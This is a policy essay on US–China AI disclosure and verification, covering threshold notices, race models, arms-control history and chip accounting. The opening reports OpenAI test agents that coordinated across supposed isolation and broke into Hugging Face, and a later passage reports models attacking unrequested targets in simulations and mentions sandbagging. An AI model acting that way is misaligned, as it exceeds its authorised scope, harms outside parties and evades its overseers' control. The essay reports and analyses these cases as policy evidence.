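In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform developers use to share AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's technical report.

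If the victim had been a Chinese platform and the September incident channel had already existed, Washington would still have had nothing useful to send for nine days after the attack began, because the company responsible did not yet know it was responsible. Meanwhile, Chinese investigators would have been examining a coordinated intrusion by hundreds of agents and might well have suspected a government. Christopher LaRoche's warning about mistaking a technical event for an attack applies best to this period. A channel alone cannot shorten that period, but better monitoring inside the company could.

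The channel would have been valuable from 20 July, because American officials could have used it to explain that the agents had acted without orders, send technical evidence and describe how OpenAI was containing them. Messages like these might prevent retaliation, and a threshold notice could not replace them.

Even if Washington had faithfully reported every incident, its reports would have covered only the older systems that had caused trouble, not Astra, which took no part in the attack. OpenAI was preparing Astra, which had greater cyber abilities, while investigators were still working out what the July agents had done. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats the break-in and the early evidence on Astra as two separate developments.

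### What Beijing can read

OpenAI's September post on Astra contains much more than a yes-or-no notice would. The model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have been trained on some of those flaws, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

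Anthropic publishes a similar level of detail. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it describes the two models as the strongest in cybersecurity that it has released and compares results on named tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. A Chinese analyst can follow these scores from one model to the next and estimate how fast American systems are improving.

The companies don't publish everything. Anthropic, for instance, has removed some passages from its risk report on Mythos Preview and shows them only to staff and selected outside reviewers. The bigger weakness for Beijing is that the companies decide when to publish. Astra's one-day figure reflects OpenAI's choice to announce an uncertain result the next morning. A company that waited for the finished system card could have left Beijing, and everyone else, uninformed until the release.

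### What Washington can test

The United States can download many leading Chinese models. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of benchmarks in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber abilities. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI and AISI measured different things, so their figures need not conflict.

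They later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model did better than GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks and could not complete the hardest stages of exploit development. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

Testing a model after its release gives no warning time for that model, since criminals can download it on the same day as the testers. American defenders get their warning because Chinese models lag behind American ones. If an American laboratory had a model of the same ability half a year earlier, defenders have had half a year to prepare for the Chinese one. O'Brien and colleagues argue more generally that watching the most advanced models gives defenders time before the same abilities become cheap and common.

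AISI's figures suggest that an open-weight model as capable as Astra would arrive roughly four to seven months after Astra's rollout on 3 September 2026, between early January and early April 2027. Defenders would then have about five to eight months to prepare, counted from OpenAI's first statement on 7 August. The same calculation for Mythos Preview, counted from 7 April, gives August to November 2026. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, put open models five to seven months behind in June, and raised the prospect of their soon having abilities like those of Mythos.

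The forecast could easily be wrong in either direction. AISI measured the lag on weaker models, and Kimi K3's poor results on the hardest tasks suggest the lag may be longer at Astra's level. But if the lag keeps shrinking, defenders will have less time to prepare for each new kind of attack. AISI pointed out this danger, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

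### Chinese risk reports

Chinese institutions also publish on dangerous capabilities, though less about the systems that companies keep in-house. In its July 2025 evaluation, the Shanghai AI Lab used "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable danger. None of the models it tested crossed the yellow line for cyberattack. The evaluation is useful evidence of how Chinese researchers set thresholds, but it mostly covered models already on the market. It also took place a year before Astra, so the cyber result is a poor guide to Chinese models now.

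TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards, issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It covers misuse for weapons and loss of human control, and calls for grading risks by severity. The framework could help the two governments agree on terms for a notice. But it is guidance, and does not require companies to publish what their best unreleased models can do.

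Each government can also spy. Satellite images may show how much power and cooling a data centre has, but not whether the model inside can carry out a cyberattack on a bank. To learn that, an intelligence service would need a human source or access to the developer's network. Neither country discloses how often its spying succeeds, so any estimate of what each government still misses is partly guesswork.

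### Who loses more?

The blind spot is models that nobody outside has tested or described: unreleased models, models a company uses only in-house, and military systems. For example, CAISI compared only publicly released models, so its eight-month figure is weak evidence of what a Chinese developer might be running privately.

The United States probably loses more information than China does because the accords don't have both countries exchange threshold notices about commercial models. Chinese officials already read about American results, sometimes within a day, but American officials have no equally regular source on unreleased Chinese models.

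The United States does not necessarily lose more safety. As long as American models are ahead, a hidden Chinese model will usually have abilities that American defenders have already seen in their own laboratories. If Chinese developers held models back for six weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the four-to-seven-month cushion would shrink to roughly two and a half to five and a half months, which is uncomfortable but still gives defenders some time. A threshold notice from Beijing would help Washington most if American models turned out not to be ahead, or if a Chinese laboratory had moved ahead unnoticed in one dangerous area.

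China's early warning is less secure than the Astra case suggests. Chinese laboratories are behind on the published tests, so their work cannot show China's defenders what the next American model will do. Beijing depends on documents that American companies could delay or stop publishing, or that a future US administration could restrict. No system card would describe a classified model that the American military had adapted for attack. The loss of warning could be largest for military systems on both sides, but there is no public evidence with which to measure it.

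### A government has to know before it can tell

Neither government can share a test result it has not received. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful models to report certain test results, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. O'Brien and colleagues had already found the system weak. It relied on a legal power the government had previously used for limited surveys of the defence industry, and no central office had the job of collecting reports and passing them to the agencies that could respond. Companies feared that officials would leak trade secrets. Employees who wanted to report a danger had no whistleblower protection, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

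In the 2026 cases, much still depended on goodwill. On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it would work with government agencies to test Astra. Anthropic offered to help the government evaluate Mythos while it was fighting a government designation in court, but Platformer could not establish whether officials had accepted. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of their risk assessments for models in internal use. On paper, this fills part of the gap, but that office has no role in talks with China.

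China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment for many services offered to the public, but exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The exemption therefore covers in-house models, which matter most for early warning. Chinese officials have informal ways of getting answers from companies, and may know much more than the rules require companies to tell them. Even so, the US government would be unwise to treat silence from China's government as proof that no Chinese model had reached a threshold.

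### Which office picks up the telephone

Once a government has the information, the two sides must decide which office sends it and which receives it. Bessent's Treasury has led the American side of the AI talks. The Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army have a separate working group on crisis communication, which held its first meeting in Washington on 2–3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. If an AI agent broke into a military network, both sets of officials would have grounds to handle the case.

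The Treasury also helped draft the latest American curbs on technology exports to China, as did the State Department, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. A Chinese official deciding whether to report a breakthrough would have to consider that the department receiving the message might use it to argue for tighter controls. American officials would worry similarly about the Chinese ministries that support domestic AI firms.

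Channels can also close when relations are worst. Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the countries agreed to reopen it, but UA.News describes contacts since then as limited. A threshold notice sent in calm times would at least arrive before such a breakdown, while an incident notice is more likely to be needed during one.

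### When the test is wrong

A developer may honestly but wrongly report that a model is below a threshold. Several experts interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues thought existing tests could miss serious dangers. They also said a test built for one company's model may not work on another's, which would be a particular problem between two countries with different developers and standards.

Results depend on how hard the testers try. AISI acknowledged that its set-up probably slightly understated the open-weight models' capabilities, because it had not looked for the methods that would get the most out of them. A model may also perform badly on purpose (sandbagging), and Anthropic devotes part of the Mythos card to checking for this. Results also depend on which version is tested. OpenAI's published scores for Astra on the newer V8 flaws came from the version for approved security users, whereas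 the public version refuses much of this work. If one government reported on the restricted version and the other on the unrestricted one, their notices would not be comparable.

Predicting what a model will do without instructions is harder still. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original exercise, and Astra never did. AISI later ran a different simulation with a pre-release Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, against 6.3 percent for Sol, according to a September report by The Next Web. Both results may be accurate, since the tests differed, but a government relying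 only on OpenAI's figures would have concluded that Astra was the safer model.

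## Does knowing a rival's capabilities make a race safer or more dangerous?

The case for threshold notices depends on a better-informed rival being a safer one. A government that learns of a dangerous foreign system may repair its software, but it may also tell its laboratories to skip their tests to catch up. Researchers have built formal models of this choice, and in one of the first about AI, openness made the race more dangerous.

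### Racing with and without secrets

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

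A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if its rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams, with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, don't know even their own capabilities, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cut its safety from 100% to 99% would raise that chance by half a percentage point, but it would also run a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

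If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a weak team knows that it will probably lose unless it skimps on safety. In equilibrium, where neither team could do better by changing only its own choice, each sets its safety at half its capability. A team at 1.6 chooses 0.8, and a team at 0.4 chooses only 0.2. Averaged over all the capabilities the two teams might have, the risk of disaster is one in three.

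If both capabilities are public, the gap between them matters most. Suppose team A has a capability of 1.6 and team B has 1.4. B would drop every precaution if that were enough to win, which would give it a score of 1.4. A must therefore keep its own score at 1.4 or higher, which limits its safety level to 0.2 and makes the risk of disaster 80%. If each team had known only its own capability, A would have chosen a safety level of 0.8 and won with a risk of 20%.

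Openness helps when the teams are far apart. If B's capability is only 0.4, A can take every precaution and still win, so publishing the capabilities cuts the risk from 20% to zero. Over all possible pairs, however, openness adds more risk in close races than it removes in lopsided ones, and the average risk is about 42%.

For two teams, the general formulas are short. A team's safety level is µ/2*e* when nobody knows anything and *c*/(1 + *e*) when each knows only itself. When everything is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*. No level can exceed 1. The formulas give these risks of disaster:

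| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows only itself | Everything is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A high µ means that a team's skill matters more to winning than skimping on safety, which makes every race safer. A high µ helps less when capabilities are public, because the risk can then be high whenever the teams are close in capability. When capabilities are private, the risk is high only if both teams are weak.

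Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information means more danger. That is clearly true when teams go from knowing nothing to knowing their own strength, but no accord could reverse this change, because laboratories test their own models. A decision about disclosure depends on the last two columns of the table, and in the bottom row openness is safer. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when enmity and µ are low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

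### How much a small lead matters

In the 2013 model, the team with the better score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes luck. Two states race for a dangerous military technology, and a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if it is 5 and 88% if it is 10.

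In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is safer than private information while *m* is below about 6, and riskier above it. When *m* is low, luck plays a large part, so even a state that knows its rival is close gains little by skimping on safety, and openness mostly reassures states that are far apart. When *m* is high, small leads decide the race, and states that know they are close skimp on safety to get ahead.

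The harm above that point may be small. If *m* rises without limit, the race becomes the one modeled in 2013, and the formulas above give a risk of about 49.5% at these values whether capabilities are private or public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's life and high once the path is clear. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed so much that American officials could forecast when they would have a bomb. They spent far more on the project, and in 1945 they went ahead with the first test although Edward Teller had feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere. (His colleagues had by then shown this to be improbable.)

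Two other cases from Emery-Xu and colleagues concern close rivals. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in public view in October 1957. The United States, which had not been hurrying, launched its own within four months. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons, assembling its first in 1979 and five more by 1990, and no rival raced to match it. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, and a historian could explain each in other ways.

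People who learn they are behind may also react differently from the states in the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a state that knows it is far behind to stop competing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had volunteers choose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of private risk, and it reports the opposite, that falling behind drives unsafe development. A game with volunteers is weak evidence about governments, but it is a reason to doubt that a laggard would accept its position. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of states racing with risky technology, the laggard's restraint is conditional. It holds back until it has caught up if its rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable.

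Both of the main models also have each side choose its safety level once, so neither can respond to what the other does. In a race that lasts years, rivals can slow down together, but each then needs to see that the other has slowed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. This favours disclosure, but only for governments that want to slow down, and Washington and Beijing have so far not agreed to do so.

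### What ignorance cost in the missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and it launched Sputnik in October. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to an internal CIA history (1970). The United States planned to have 24 of its Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. Politicians and journalists called the difference the missile gap.

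The agencies lowered their forecast over the next two years, but not nearly enough. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode, include a study that compares the forecast of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have:

| Middle of | Actual Soviet launchers | Forecast by the Air Force | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
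| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The analysts had good evidence of Soviet missile tests, because they could track the missiles in flight, but almost none of production or deployment. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960, which ended the flights. Analysts who found no launch sites could not tell whether there were none or they had looked in the wrong places. According to the CIA history, they refused to take the lack of evidence as a sign that the missiles did not exist.

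Where evidence was missing, other people made guesses that suited them. In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure of 500 Soviet missiles to an earlier forecast of 500 Soviet bombers. When the bombers failed to appear, Air Force intelligence used the same number for missiles. An executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington, who was preparing to run for president, took up the claim.

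Photographs from Corona, the first American spy satellite programme, settled whether the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Corona's first successful flight, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. By September, American intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, which was still too high.

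Meanwhile, Washington had started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programmes. Emery-Xu and colleagues count 40 American intercontinental missiles in 1961, against four Soviet ones, and more than 1,000 American ones by 1965. They blame private information, arguing that American leaders raced because they believed they were behind, and that the Soviet Union might have prevented this by credibly sharing its true position.

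The dates support only part of that argument. Most of the thousand missiles arrived after September 1961, when the government already knew it was ahead. Some programmes may have been too far along or had too much political support to stop, and some officials may have wanted a large lead anyway. The episode is good evidence that a government can start a build-up because it doesn't know its rival's strength, but much weaker evidence that finding out will end it. It also concerns how many missiles were built, whereas the risk in both models comes from skimping on safety.

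The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and in February 1959 he announced that missiles were in mass production. These declarations of Soviet capabilities were false. Americans would have learned from an honest declaration that the Soviet Union had almost nothing to retaliate with, which is the kind of weakness that a state in an arms control deal would fear to expose.

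### Which race are the United States and China in?

Both governments have a fair idea who is ahead. Tests by American and British institutes put the best released Chinese models between four and eight months behind, and Chinese officials can read the scores of American commercial models. For released systems, the race is therefore already close to the public case in the theoretical race models, in which each side knows the other's capabilities. A disclosure agreement would mainly affect in-house and military systems, where each side knows its own strength but has to guess the other's.

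Whether a lag of four months makes the race close depends on how much time a developer can save by skimping on precautions. In the 2013 model, a team that drops all its precautions gains one point. Suppose that point is worth six weeks, about the time Anthropic used Mythos Preview in-house before announcing it. A lead of four months is then nearly three points, and an American developer could take every precaution without fear of a Chinese rival catching up. If full precautions take a year, the same lead is only a third of a point, and at *e* = 1 the leader would accept a two-in-three risk of disaster. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much time, computing power and staff full precautions take, though this matters more to the answer than the exact length of the lag.

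The closest competitor of an American developer is probably another American developer. In the 2013 model, the leader sets its precautions according to the progress of the second-placed team, so if OpenAI led, it would respond to Anthropic or Google. News about a Chinese AI system would change OpenAI's behaviour only if its developer turned out to be closer behind than those two. Chinese developers have domestic rivals too, and a model with only two states leaves out the competition within each country.

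The two governments' enmity is harder to judge. At *e* = 1, Washington would consider a safe Chinese victory in AI no better than a catastrophe that also struck the United States. Some American politicians may think so, but *e* is probably lower for a government that seeks time for trade deals and agrees on an incident channel. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity in their sense can also be high between less bitter rivals if the technology is expected to shift power greatly.

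Decisiveness, the degree to which small leads count, has probably risen. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about language models, partly because experts thought human-level AI was decades away. Since then, developers have improved these models steadily enough that analysts forecast when the next rival will match them, which looks more like a decisive race. But the race may never end, and the leader's advantage may not last, because a country that comes second with one model can release another a few months later.

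Another reason the models' assumption of a single winner fits AI poorly is that a Chinese open-weight model with weak safeguards can cause harm even if an American model is better. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a version in which the loser's precautions also affect the outcome. They find it more dangerous, because each side bears less of the harm from its own carelessness and the loser tends to be more careless.

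Finally, in both models, a state that learns of a rival's progress can only race harder or relax. It cannot use the information to defend itself, for example by patching its software or warning its power companies. The models therefore include the main drawback of disclosure but omit its main benefit, early warning.

### What a single word gives away

A threshold notice can still cause the problem, even though it contains much less than the exact figures in the models. Suppose that two countries in the first race above (µ = 2, *e* = 1) set a capability threshold of 1, and each must report whether it has reached it.

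If both countries report yes, each learns that the other's capability is between 1 and 2. Under the method Armstrong and colleagues use for private information, each then chooses a safety level equal to half the amount by which its own capability exceeds the threshold. A country at 1.6 would choose 0.3, compared with 0.8 without notices. The notices raise the average risk for such pairs from one in six to two in three, the same level that disclosing exact figures would produce.

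If both countries report no, their precautions stay the same, because weak countries in this model were already skimping on them. If only one reports yes, exact figures would reduce the average risk from one in four to one in six, since most such pairs are far apart in capability. A yes-or-no notice might not reduce the risk that much, because the leader still does not know whether its rival is far below the threshold or just under it.

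The effect should be smaller for the US and China. The hypothetical countries start out not knowing each other's strength, whereas American and Chinese officials already expect the lag between them to be months. A cyberattack threshold also measures one dangerous ability rather than overall progress. And when an American system crosses the threshold, that is often already public, as it was for Astra.

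A yes from China could still give American officials new information. If Beijing had reported on 6 September 2026, a month after OpenAI's first finding, that an unreleased Chinese model had reached Astra's level, American officials would have learned from the dates of the two notices, even without scores, that China's lag was far shorter than they thought. That would have given them a good reason to hurry with repairs and an equally good reason to press American companies to cut their testing.

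If China said no, that could have the opposite effect, much as satellite photographs in 1961 disproved the "missile gap", the American belief that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles. But Washington would have to believe China's answer without being able to check it, because it has no equivalent of Corona, the satellite program that took those photographs.

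## Can verification be added later if nothing is declared now?

Washington has few ways to check a Chinese denial today, but a supporter of the present accords could reply that checking can wait. The two governments could talk first, become familiar with each other, and send in inspectors once they had agreed on something worth inspecting. The United States and the Soviet Union followed roughly this order with nuclear missiles. Whether this would work for AI depends on how much inspectors could learn years from now about what the two countries have today.

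### What a first declaration is for

A baseline declaration is like the opening count in a warehouse audit. An auditor who knows that the warehouse held 500 crates in January, and that 200 arrived and 300 left during the year, will expect 400 in December. If there are only 350, the warehouse has to account for the other 50. An auditor without the January figure can still count 350 crates, but has no reason to think any are missing.

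A declaration also commits a government to a claim that later evidence can contradict. Suppose a country says it owns 800,000 advanced chips, and shipping records later show that it had already received 900,000. It must then account for the difference. If it had never given a figure, its rival would still learn something new from the records, but they wouldn't be evidence of a lie.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), builds its scheme for AI on this idea. Companies and cloud providers declare their large computing clusters and what they use them for, and inspectors then test whether the declarations are correct and complete. A list of nine data centres may describe all nine accurately and still be incomplete because there is a tenth. Completeness is usually harder to check because inspectors have to look for something nobody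 has told them about.

### Fifteen years from limits to inspectors

The first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) is the best evidence that limits can come before declarations. According to the PIR Center (2024), a Russian research institute, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated for a year and a half before agreeing in May 1971 to aim for a permanent treaty on missile defences and some restrictions on offensive weapons. A year later they signed an interim agreement that froze the number of fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles without stating how many either side had.

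Moscow did not give Washington a list of its missiles, so Washington relied on its own count. The Soviet force grew from around 1,000 intercontinental missiles to around 1,500 during the SALT I talks, according to the magazine Russian Life (2007). American satellites could follow this growth because missile silos are large concrete shafts that take many months to build. The first few US–Soviet arms treaties had no verification apart from national technical means, such as satellites, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). In SALT I, each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

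Vague terms in the agreement caused more trouble than hidden silos did. It barred both sides from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the negotiators never agreed on how big a light missile could be. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the missile it replaced, and American critics accused it of cheating. The United States could observe the new missile by satellite, but without an agreed size limit it could not tell whether the missile counted as light or heavy.

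In SALT II, signed in June 1979, the two governments did agree on how many missile launchers and heavy bombers each side had. Their memorandum, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, listed 574 heavy bombers for the United States and 156 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet total, including missile launchers, was 2,504. The treaty, published by the American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, limited each side to 2,400 at first and 2,250 from 1981, so anyone could work out that the Soviet Union would have to remove about 250.

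American intelligence already had a good idea of these totals, but the agreed figures also showed what each side thought it was counting. The Soviet figure of 156 left out the Backfire, a bomber that some Americans believed could reach the United States, so the negotiators had to deal with it in separate statements. In the treaty, which the US Senate never voted on, the two sides also agreed to keep the data up to date through a joint commission.

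Inspections began only with the INF Treaty of December 1987, which banned land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other how many of these missiles and launchers they had, what they looked like and where they were kept. In July and August 1988, inspectors visited the listed sites to check the declarations. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, while inspectors checked the destruction against the declared totals. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) credits new ways of verifying missiles with helping to make the treaty possible.

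The declarations also determined where inspectors could go, because their right of access was mostly limited to declared sites. A party could cheat by leaving something off the list, but the omission could still be discovered. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. The Soviet declaration had not mentioned them, and Moscow said it had transferred them before signing. Washington could at least base a protest on the written declaration.

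For START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to show each other weapons before the "baseline data inspections" began, according to an agreement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors could then recognise what they were counting. An AI agreement would need a similar step, because officials cannot compare their totals of advanced chips until they agree on which processors count.

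The record therefore partly supports the view that verification can be added later. Verification came fifteen years after the first limits, but the missiles remained countable throughout, and each side had been counting the other's from above since before the talks began.

### North Korea's plutonium

Inspectors can learn a great deal even from a false declaration. On 4 May 1992 North Korea gave an initial report on its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries are diverting such material to weapons. The IAEA recorded in 1993 that inspections began the same month as the report, to verify that it was correct and judge whether it was complete.

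North Korean officials showed the inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, which they said they had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. The inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste. Because both come from the same spent fuel, plutonium and waste from one operation should have matching mixes of isotopes, the slightly different forms of an element, but these did not match. The waste implied that there was some plutonium North Korea had not declared, although the IAEA could not tell whether it was grams or kilograms.

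The samples could also be used to date when the plutonium was purified, because one isotope of plutonium slowly decays into americium, which starts to build up again after purification. The agency's analyses pointed to several operations instead of one.

North Korea's report was useful because it was specific. If North Korea had declared only that its programme was peaceful, the same samples would have been suspicious but would not have contradicted the declaration. The IAEA still says the dispute centres on the mismatch between the declared plutonium and the waste.

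In May 1994, as North Korea was removing fuel from its reactor, the agency's director, Hans Blix, reported that his inspectors had been unable to take samples properly. Within days they might no longer be able to verify whether the country had diverted plutonium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994). Each rod's position in the reactor would have helped to show how long it had been there, but once workers had mixed up the rods, inspectors could not recover that evidence later.

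The inspectors left North Korea at the end of 2002. In an assessment the next year, the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, called information on the country's later steps "totally unconfirmed". It expected any new freeze to begin with more uncertainty about the plutonium than the old one did. A paper published on 38 North, a website about North Korea, describes willingness to declare all enrichment and reprocessing plants as a "basic threshold" for a lasting agreement.

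### What the two governments would declare about AI

A full AI baseline would cover chips, data centres, large training runs and evaluation results. They differ in how easily an outsider can check them and in how well the evidence keeps:

| Declared item | Checks without the other side's help | Checks with its help | Hard to recover years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Customs and sales records, spying | Visits to count a random sample and compare serial numbers | Chips that owners have scrapped, resold or moved |
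| Data centres | Satellite images, power use | Site visits, building plans | Small sites, which look ordinary from above |
| Large training runs | Rough guesses from construction and power use | Re-running parts of a declared run, sensors on the chips | Runs for which nobody kept the data, code and intermediate results |
| Evaluation results | Testing of open-weight models | Tests of closed models on secure computers | Results for models that developers have altered or deleted |

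One objection to declaring data centres is that an enemy could use the list to target them. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same danger when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. They consider declarations about how chips are used much more sensitive, because these would include a company's models and training methods.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks on computing jobs that occupy thousands of advanced chips for months. Chips could keep signed records of what they compute. Devices on the network could sample the data passing between chips. Sensors could measure power use. A trusted computer could re-run random parts of a declared job and check for roughly the same result. The remaining layers are protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services.

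The sensor readings are of little use without a declaration to compare them with. Suppose a company declares that a data centre spent March training one model, a job that should have taken 60 percent of the site's capacity. The re-run confirms that the job was real, but the sensors show the chips working at 95 percent all month. The inspectors then know that something else was running. If the company had declared nothing, they would know only that the data centre was busy.

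The verification layers that rely on people are closest to being usable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. It rates AI evaluators that would examine secret data and report only a harmless final result as moderately feasible, in one to four years.

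The technical layers need much more work. Current chips have security features that might support signed records, but Baker and colleagues doubt these would withstand attacks by a determined state. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. If chips already in use proved insecure, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External devices would be easier to fit to existing chips, but they give less precise results, and the strongest versions would require new hardware next to the chips.

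Harack and colleagues are similarly cautious about the present but more hopeful about the future. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. For a system that detects and responds to computing emergencies, which is more ambitious than the September incident channel, their answer changes only from "no" to "maybe" over the same period. Their scheme requires each side to demonstrate that it complies, because satellites and spies cannot reliably reveal how a rival is using its chips.

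*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) relies less on cooperation. Five of its ten methods need little or none: satellite sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Governments already use these for other purposes, though a country that cheats could put a data centre underground or inside a power plant. Three methods require visits to data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The last two depend on chips that report their own location or how they are used, and these still need research. Even the remote methods work better when a country has declared its facilities. In the paper's customs example, inspectors look for a surge of chip imports far beyond what the declared facilities need.

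### One million chips, give or take 10 percent

An invented example shows how an error in the first count persists. Suppose Washington estimates that China owns 1,000,000 advanced chips, and knows the total only to within 10 percent, so the true figure could be anywhere from 900,000 to 1,100,000. The two countries then agree to track every chip. Over two years China acquires 500,000 more and scraps 100,000, and the tracking is perfect. The sum for the inspectors is:

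hidden chips = opening stock + new chips − scrapped chips − chips counted

The inspectors count 1,400,000 chips. If the opening stock was 1,000,000, nothing is missing, but if it was 1,100,000, then 100,000 chips are somewhere else, and even perfect tracking since the start would not reveal them. The gap could reach 200,000 if China started with 1,100,000 chips but persuaded the inspectors that it had started with 900,000.

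China could also lie in a declaration, but inspectors would then have a way to catch the lie. Suppose China declares 1,000,000 chips with their serial numbers when it really has 1,100,000. Inspectors use the makers' sales records to get the serial numbers of 50 chips, picked at random from all those that had reached China by the declaration date. One chip in 11 is missing from the list, so the chance that all 50 are on it is (10/11)⁵⁰, or less than 1 percent. Without a list, inspectors would have nothing to compare the 50 numbers with and could conclude only that the chips had been sold.

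The calculation works only if the sales records cover the hidden chips. The records probably wouldn't cover smuggled chips, and a Chinese manufacturer might not share its records. Inspectors would need informants to find those chips, or would have to come across them during a visit.

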